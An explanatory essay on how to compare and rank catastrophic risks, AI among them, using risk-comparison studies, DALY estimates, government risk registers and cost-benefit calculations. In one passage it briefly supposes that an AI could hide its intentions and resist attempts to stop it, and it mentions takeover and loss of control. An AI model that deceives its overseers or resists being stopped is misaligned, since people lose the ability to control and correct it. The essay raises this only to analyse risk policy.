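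Some critics regard these reactions as errors that governments should ignore. In experiments, people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, partly because dramatic deaths are easier to remember. If a government prevents one dreaded death with money that could have prevented ten ordinary ones, nine more people die, and it is hard to tell their families that those deaths mattered less because they were less frightening.

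Others reply that people care about things a death count leaves out. A climber chooses the danger and enjoys the climb, whereas a family living near a reactor may have had no say in where it was built. An accident that kills a thousand people in one town may also destroy the town. Unfamiliarity can also be a sensible indication that a risk is uncertain. Few of the people who distrusted the reactor figures in 1975 had studied the fault trees, but Lewis and colleagues confirmed that the figures were much less certain than they looked.

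Both sides are partly right, because the reactions mix beliefs with values. Someone who thinks tornadoes kill more Americans than falls is wrong, since Rasmussen's table lists 91 deaths from tornadoes in a year and 17,827 from falls. But preferring a larger risk taken by choice to a smaller one imposed by others is a value, which death counts can't correct.

Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked 117 people to act as jurors in an invented case against a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All of them learned that attending the school for three years carried a lifetime risk of 0.23 deaths per million students. Of those who received only this figure, 54% found the company guilty of exposing people to an unreasonable risk. Another group also saw a table that gave 11 deaths per million for eating peanut butter every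 day and 170 for diet soft drinks, and read an expert's view that the school was safe. In that group, 30% voted guilty.

Another group of jurors saw the same table, then read a critique by an opposing expert, and 52% voted guilty. The critique pointed out that the children had no choice about attending, and that accepting one risk doesn't commit anyone to accepting a smaller one. It also argued that asbestos levels might sometimes be much higher than the average used in the calculation. The critique may have appealed to the jurors' values or made them distrust the number. Either way, one page of criticism cancelled the effect of a table that put the asbestos risk at about a fiftieth of the risk from peanut butter.

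### Which comparisons do people accept?

Slovic had already helped write a manual for managers of chemical plants, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Sandman and Slovic, 1988). It ranked risk comparisons by how acceptable the three expected a plant's neighbours to find them. The last column of the table adds a counterpart for AI.

| Rank | Type of comparison | Chemical plant | AI |
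|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times, against a standard, or by different estimates | Risk this year and last year | Extinction risk according to superforecasters and AI experts |
| 2 | Acting or not acting, alternative solutions, or the same risk elsewhere | Risk with and without new filters | Catastrophe risk with slow and rapid AI progress |
| 3 | Average and peak risk, or one source and all sources of the same harm | The plant's share of all local cancers | AI's share of all catastrophe risk |
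| 4 | Risk and cost, risk and benefit, or two specific causes of the same harm | Cancer from the plant and from chest X-rays | Extinction by AI and by asteroid |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Cancer from the plant and death by lightning | Extinction by AI and a fatal car crash |

The chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* explains that a comparison ranks low if the person making it seems to be deciding for others what they should accept. A manager who tells people at a public meeting that the plant is safer than their drive there seems to claim that anyone who drives has lost the right to object. Most of the comparisons in the 1975 reactor summary would fall into the bottom two ranks.

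Covello and colleagues based the ranking on their experience and had not tested it. Roth, Morgan and colleagues tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They showed four diverse groups 14 statements from the manual, in which the manager of a plant in a small town explains the cancer risk from ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise surgical instruments. The groups judged the statements on seven measures of acceptability, and none correlated with the manual's ranking. People rated comparisons of unrelated risks fairly well, although the manual had warned that these could provoke outrage.

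Roth and colleagues suggested this was because the statement about unrelated risks said its only purpose was to put the risk in context, and did not argue that people should therefore accept the plant. Slovic and colleagues agreed that this was probably critical. They also noted that the imagined meeting was calm, and expected unrelated comparisons to do worse with an angry or distrustful audience.

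Later experiments supported neither explanation. Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, repeated the study with more than 200 residents of New Jersey and added a version in which the town and the plant were in conflict. The ratings did not match the manual's ranking in either version, and individuals differed widely in which comparisons they preferred. Johnson (2004), in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, then tested 303 residents and gave some of them comparisons that ended "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." Even adding this sentence did not lower the ratings, but the comparisons did not significantly reduce people's estimates of the risk either.

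People were reacting to an imaginary factory, and they might be less forgiving if their own children lived beside a real one. Still, the evidence is fairly strong that the manual's ranking does not predict which comparisons people like. In a later note on the manual, Sandman conceded that research had not supported all of its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stood by its warning about the lowest-ranked comparisons.

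But people can like a comparison that misleads them. For example, the manual's scenario gives the risk as 0.007 extra cancers *a year* among 3,500 people, while several of its model statements give 0.007 over *70 years*. The first risk is 70 times the second, and asking an audience how acceptable the statements sounded would not reveal the discrepancy. The higher-ranked comparisons are still useful for AI, whether or not audiences prefer them, because they usually compare the same harm over the same period.

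### Asteroids, electricity and nuclear war

A chart that puts AI beside asteroids has the same weakness as the 1975 reactor chart, because it compares a judgement with a measured frequency. The reactor chart made reactors look almost harmless, whereas an asteroid chart makes AI look enormously dangerous. On Ord's figures, AI is 100,000 times as likely as an asteroid or comet to cause an existential catastrophe. Combining his asteroid figure with the AI estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study gives a multiple of about 1,600 for the sceptics and 260,000 for the worried group. Even the sceptics' estimate makes AI the larger danger, so that ranking is fairly robust, but the size of the multiple depends heavily on whose estimate is used.

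The other hazards in a comparison may also affect people's own estimates. This could partly explain why the public survey alongside the 2022 tournament got such different answers when it included examples of very unlikely events, although the organisers switched from percentages to odds at the same time. Someone who first hears about AI risk next to lightning strikes may well judge it differently from someone who first hears about it next to nuclear war.

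People who compare AI with electricity are usually talking about how fast AI will spread and whether society can adapt. We can learn little from electricity's safety record about the chance of an AI catastrophe. According to Rasmussen's table, electrocution killed 1,148 Americans in a year, but in separate accidents, and no fault in a power station could have killed everyone. Electricity could still be a good guide to how AI will change offices and factories.

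Makrehchi compares AI to the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, to earlier computing for the way it spreads, and to nuclear technology for its potential to cause irreversible harm. One of his tests for whether AI is still behaving like a normal technology is whether schools, labour markets and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Evidence could therefore count against the comparison with electricity. But most of that evidence would concern everyday uses, and schools could still be adapting well when someone used AI to start a pandemic.

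The nuclear comparison has limits too. Makrehchi points out that nuclear weapons need rare materials and complex facilities, while an AI model can be copied easily once its weights are public. Inspectors would struggle to find every copy. So even if AI could be as destructive as nuclear weapons, arms-control treaties might not work as well for it.

*Today's AI Threat*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. It objects to comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack because such all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. In a nuclear winter, harm spreads through the climate and the food supply in ways that are hard to predict. The essay describes AI as a similar disruption of global systems, one that has already begun with disinformation,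 political polarisation and fake media that erode people's shared sense of reality.

The essay usefully corrects the picture of AI disaster as a single explosion. It is less fair to the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which it criticises, because the signatories never claimed that an AI disaster would unfold like a nuclear attack. Nuclear winter is not a milder comparison either, because so many people could starve.

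The comparison is also weakest where the essay applies it. Scientists can study each step of a nuclear winter, from the fires to the famine, even though every step is uncertain. Nobody has described a similar chain from disinformation to billions of deaths. Disinformation could still make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by making it harder for governments to agree during a nuclear crisis, but we can't use the analogy to estimate how much more likely. The analogy also fits an AI takeover poorly because an AI, unlike soot, could hide its intentions and respond to attempts to stop it.

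## How should governments rank AI against other threats?

Governments cannot use analogies to decide how much to spend on AI risk and how much on pandemics or smoking. In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, tried to put such threats on one scale. It listed 17 threats and placed two, malicious use of AI and nuclear war followed by famine, in a separate tier because it thought either could cause human extinction by 2100.

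### Counting lost years of healthy life

The Commission measured threats in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. COVID-19 cost about 500 million of them. Every threat on the list should cost at least 1 billion between now and 2100, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?*

To estimate how much of this loss governments could prevent, the researchers modelled the best and worst plausible futures and took the difference. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that obesity, including poor diet and inactivity, had the largest difference among the 15 threats below the top tier, at 23.1 billion DALYs. Low educational attainment and income inequality came next. Adding these figures together would count some losses twice, because the threats overlap. For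 example, better policy on either obesity or smoking might have prevented an obese smoker's death from a heart attack.

There are no past extinctions of humanity to put into a model, so the Commission took its odds from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters there gave AI a 0.4% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave it 3%. A rough calculation shows how much depends on which group to believe. If extinction killed 9 billion people who had 40 years left on average, it would cost 360 billion DALYs. That is more than the 246 billion the Commission expects from all disease and injury by 2100. Multiplying by the odds gives:

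superforecasters: 0.4% × 360 billion ≈ 1.4 billion DALYs

AI experts: 3% × 360 billion ≈ 11 billion DALYs

Extinction from AI barely qualifies for the list at the superforecasters' odds. At the experts' odds, it is about half as large a threat as obesity, and it would rank above obesity if the chance of extinction were higher than 6.4%. Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years alone is well above that. The Commission published its ranking in late 2026, but the forecasters gave their odds before ChatGPT was released.

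The odds also cover more than malicious use, which is the only AI threat the Commission ranked. The tournament's question was about extinction caused by AI in any way, including by systems that nobody controls. If misuse accounted for a quarter of the experts' 3%, its share would be 2.7 billion DALYs instead of 11 billion. A health minister who worked from the list might pay for better screening of DNA orders, which could stop a terrorist, but give nothing to research on keeping AI systems under control.

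Is AI a deadlier threat than nuclear war, then? The Commission put both in the same tier, and the tournament gives little reason to separate them. The superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone, but only about half as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth, at a cost of 36 billion DALYs, the totals are:

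AI: 0.38% × 360 billion + 1.72% × 36 billion ≈ 2.0 billion

nuclear war: 0.076% × 360 billion + 3.9% × 36 billion ≈ 1.7 billion

If the smaller nuclear catastrophes killed 15% of humanity instead of 10%, nuclear war would rank above AI, at 2.4 billion. With the AI experts' 3%, AI would rank far above nuclear war. A headline writer who called AI deadlier would be choosing one of these answers. Euronews titled a 2026 article *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, but the title it supplied for social media mentioned only AI, and neither title gave the odds.

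More fundamentally, DALYs were never meant to measure extinction. Dockrill reports that education ranks so high partly because it slows population growth, and a smaller population has fewer people to fall ill. By the same logic, if everyone died in 2050, there would be no disease from 2051 onward. DALYs would include the deaths in 2050 but not the loss of the generations who would have followed.

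The Commission's decision to leave out supervolcanoes is easier to defend. At a rate of about one every 15,000 years, a supereruption has a 0.5% chance of happening by 2100, so it would have to kill 5 billion people for the expected loss to reach 1 billion DALYs. The Commission also left out mirror life, meaning microbes built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. The same reason would exclude extinction by AI, and the two cases differ mainly in that someone had already asked forecasters about AI.

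### Ranking without probabilities

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. In RAND's 2024 assessment for the department, Willis and colleagues covered the six hazards the act names but did not rank them by probability.

They gave two main reasons. They would have little confidence in any probability for a new danger such as AI, even one from a careful survey of experts. They also thought that a single number would hide more than it revealed, because the hazards work so differently. An astronomer can estimate that an asteroid about 3 km wide hits the Earth roughly once every 10 million years, but the published estimates that Willis and colleagues found for the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to above 80%.

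Instead they asked how each hazard could unfold, what it would do, how good the evidence is and what people could do about it. They considered deaths as well as damage to ecosystems, to governments and economies, and to people's ability to run their own lives. This matters for AI because a count of deaths or DALYs would give almost no weight to permanent disempowerment, which would be a disaster even if nobody died.

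They also plotted each hazard by the quality of the evidence and by how much of the world it would affect. Based on this plot, they advise governments to draw up plans where the evidence is adequate, and to fund research and choose adaptable strategies where it is poor. The plot treats unaligned artificial general intelligence separately from AI's effects on existing risks, which is sensible because a government can study how much a model helps someone make a pathogen long before it can study a superintelligence.

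This approach avoids the false precision of the 1975 reactor study. But Congress still has to divide money among six hazards, and an official who has no probabilities will probably rely on private guesses. Someone in a hurry may also mistake poor evidence for low risk. Willis and colleagues themselves warn against this, comparing it to a man looking for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there.

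### What short horizons and broad impact bands hide

Britain ranks threats by likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal security assessment, and its main readers are people who prepare for emergencies. It covers 95 risks, up from 89 the year before, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) by BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruptions. BCI reports that a pandemic and the loss of drinking water rank as the most severe, with a potentially catastrophic impact and a high likelihood.

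The risks added in July 2026 included cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water systems and the police. Defence Online (2026) describes AI as making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common, so AI can raise the rating of other risks without having its own entry.

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. The minister's answer (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) did not commit the government either way. Jarvis explained that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control. The UK Government covers the chronic risks in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which has 26 entries ranging from AI to climate change. The government therefore tracks loss of control, but nobody can look up whether it considers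 this risk more or less serious than a pandemic.

The separation is practical because a fire service needs to know what might happen soon. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), for example, covers only acute risks over the next five years. A danger that is still growing looks small over such a short period. Suppose one threat has a steady hazard of 0.2% a year, and another has 0.02% a year for the first five years and 1% a year after that.

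| | Over 5 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady threat | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Growing threat | 0.1% | 22% |

The steady threat is ten times as large as the growing one over five years, but the growing one is almost four times as large over thirty. If the best time to deal with the growing threat is before it grows, a government that ranks threats by their risk over the next five years will act too late. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected something like this pattern. Assuming slow AI progress, they put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100.

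The World Economic Forum reduces this problem in its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) by asking more than 1,300 experts to judge risks over three periods: 2026, up to 2028 and up to 2036. Readers can compare the rankings across these periods, but even the longest is only ten years.

Impact scales can hide extreme risks in a similar way. If a scale's top band is "more than 1,000 deaths", an accident with a 5% chance of killing 2,000 people would outrank a pandemic with a 1% chance of killing a million, because both would be in the top band and the accident is more likely. Yet the pandemic would kill 10,000 people on average and the accident 100.

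British officials also rate each risk by its "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines as the worst plausible form of the risk after highly unlikely variations are discounted. This probably loses little for a flood, but it can leave out most of the expected harm from a danger with a heavy tail. If an outbreak had a 99% chance of killing 100,000 people and a 1% chance of killing 30 million, three-quarters of the expected deaths would come from the 1% case that officials had set aside. A hospital can reasonably plan for the smaller outbreak, since no hospital could cope with the larger one, but a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on preventing outbreaks needs to count both.

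### What prevention is worth to people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if it counts only the lives of present citizens.

The analysis relies on the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used that figure in 2021 to decide which safety measures were worth their cost.

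Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures, such as better early warning of new diseases and research on AI safety, that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, from a starting point of about 1.85%. With 333 million Americans, and five people in nine dying in the catastrophe, the measures would save this many American lives on average:

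333 million × 0.1% × 5/9 ≈ 185,000

If we exclude people who would die of something else first, about 179,000 lives are saved. At $11.8 million each, they are worth about $2.1 trillion, five times the cost. The benefit would still exceed the cost, at about $640 billion, even if we valued each life at only $7 million and discounted the benefit at 7% a year as though all of it arrived at the end of the decade.

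Each American would pay $1,200 over ten years to lower their risk of death by about 1 in 1,900. That is $2.2 million per American life saved, or around $90,000 per life saved if foreigners are counted too.

The least certain number in the calculation is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of AI safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and some research might raise it by making AI more capable. The measures would break even if they lowered the risk by only 0.019 points, but that margin for error depends on the starting risk, which Shulman and Thornley took mostly from Toby Ord. A fall from 1.85% to 1.75% removes about a twentieth of the risk. If the true risk were a tenth as large and the measures still removed a twentieth of it, the benefit would be about $210 billion, roughly half the cost. A reader who trusts the superforecasters more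 than Ord could reasonably oppose spending $400 billion and still support a cheaper version.

The argument also supports spending money much more strongly than it supports slowing AI down. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so a rule that made it 1% smaller for a decade would cost $3 trillion. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points brings a benefit of $2.1 trillion, so the rule would have to lower it by more than that to be worthwhile.

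Some people object to using the value of a statistical life for such disasters. Economists estimate it from choices such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs, where the risk is of people dying separately. People may care more about a disaster that would also kill their children and everyone they know. In that case the calculation understates what prevention is worth to them.

This calculation leaves out most of what worries people who care about the distant future. A refuge that could keep 1,000 Americans alive through a catastrophe might save the species. But with a 1.85% chance of being needed in a given decade, it would save fewer than 19 present lives on average. Those lives are valued at about $220 million, and a government that followed the calculation strictly would pay no more than that for the refuge. Shulman and Thornley accept that citizens may be willing to pay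 something extra for humanity's survival, and that governments can count this too. But they don't think a democratic government should impose large sacrifices on unwilling citizens for the sake of future generations.

### Why the largest risk may not deserve the most money

The Commission's 23.1 billion DALYs for obesity is the gap between two futures, and no single programme would close it. The same is true of any estimate of AI risk. For a spending decision, a government needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk and what it would cost:

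value per dollar = reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm / cost

Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a $10 billion programme would cut that risk by a hundredth, or 0.05 percentage points. Suppose also that an equally deadly pandemic has a 1% chance of happening, and a $5 billion programme would cut that risk by a tenth, or 0.1 percentage points. Each dollar spent on the pandemic programme would then reduce risk four times as much, even though the AI catastrophe is five times as likely.

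For some threats, governments have almost nothing to spend money on. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supereruption, although people could prepare food supplies and evacuations. They list several ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, including building safer systems and pausing development until safety protocols are in place, but none to recover from one, because it is too unclear what it would look like. Money for AI risk therefore has to go mostly to prevention.

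Neglect matters because the first few projects in a field are usually the most useful. If every doubling of a budget removed the same amount of risk, an extra $1 billion would reduce risk about 70 times as much for a threat that receives $1 billion a year as for one that receives $100 billion. A threat can be neglected even when it tops an official list. BCI found that only 3.4% of practitioners named pandemics or other non-occupational disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years, although pandemics are among the most severe risks on the British register.

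Governments should also ask whether they could undo a measure that proves mistaken. They can end a requirement to test new models if the tests prove useless, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. Because estimates of the risk from AI differ so much, there is a good case for starting with cheap, reversible measures. However, governments that wait to take stronger measures cannot undo the delay if the danger arrives first.

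Research can be worth funding for the same reason. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, proposes valuing research on catastrophic risks by how much it would improve the cost-effectiveness of reducing them, and illustrates the method with near-Earth objects. In an invented example with AI, a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first has an even chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points and otherwise does nothing, so its average effect is 0.05 points. The second would certainly lower the risk by 0.04 points. Without more information, the government should choose the first. If a study could reveal in advance whether the first programme would work, the government could choose the second whenever it wouldn't, and the average effect would rise to 0.07 points. The study would therefore be worth up to 0.02 points of risk reduction, even though it protects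 nobody directly. A study that could not change the government's choice would be worth nothing for this purpose, however large the risk it measured.

### A format for reporting comparisons

A government could avoid many of these problems by publishing six items with every comparison: the endpoint, the period, the baseline, the range of estimates, the date of the source and the effect of the policy under discussion. The table gives these items for AI and nuclear war, using the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys.

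| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years |
| Period | To 2100 | To 2100 |
| Baseline | Total risk. Nobody has estimated how much of it would remain without AI | Total risk. It would be zero without nuclear weapons |
| Range | Median expert: 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress | Median superforecaster: 4%. Median expert: 8% |
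| Source date | May and June 2026 | 2022 |
| Effect of policy | Unknown for any specific policy | Six policies together would halve the risk by 2045, according to the median expert in 2024, but for a threshold of only 10 million deaths |

The two ranges overlap, so the table doesn't support a firm ranking. The nuclear forecasts are also four years older and come from different people. A careful official would publish the spread of individual answers, because a median can hide hundredfold disagreements among experts.

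The last row is the hardest to fill in, and it matters most for a decision. Suppose a policy would raise the chance of slow AI progress by 10 percentage points at the expense of rapid progress. The experts' medians differ by 8 points between the two scenarios, so the policy would lower the risk by about 0.8 points if speed itself causes the difference. A minister could then read:

In mid-2026, the median expert estimated a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These figures include catastrophes that might have happened without AI. The proposed policy might lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points, but nobody has tested that estimate.
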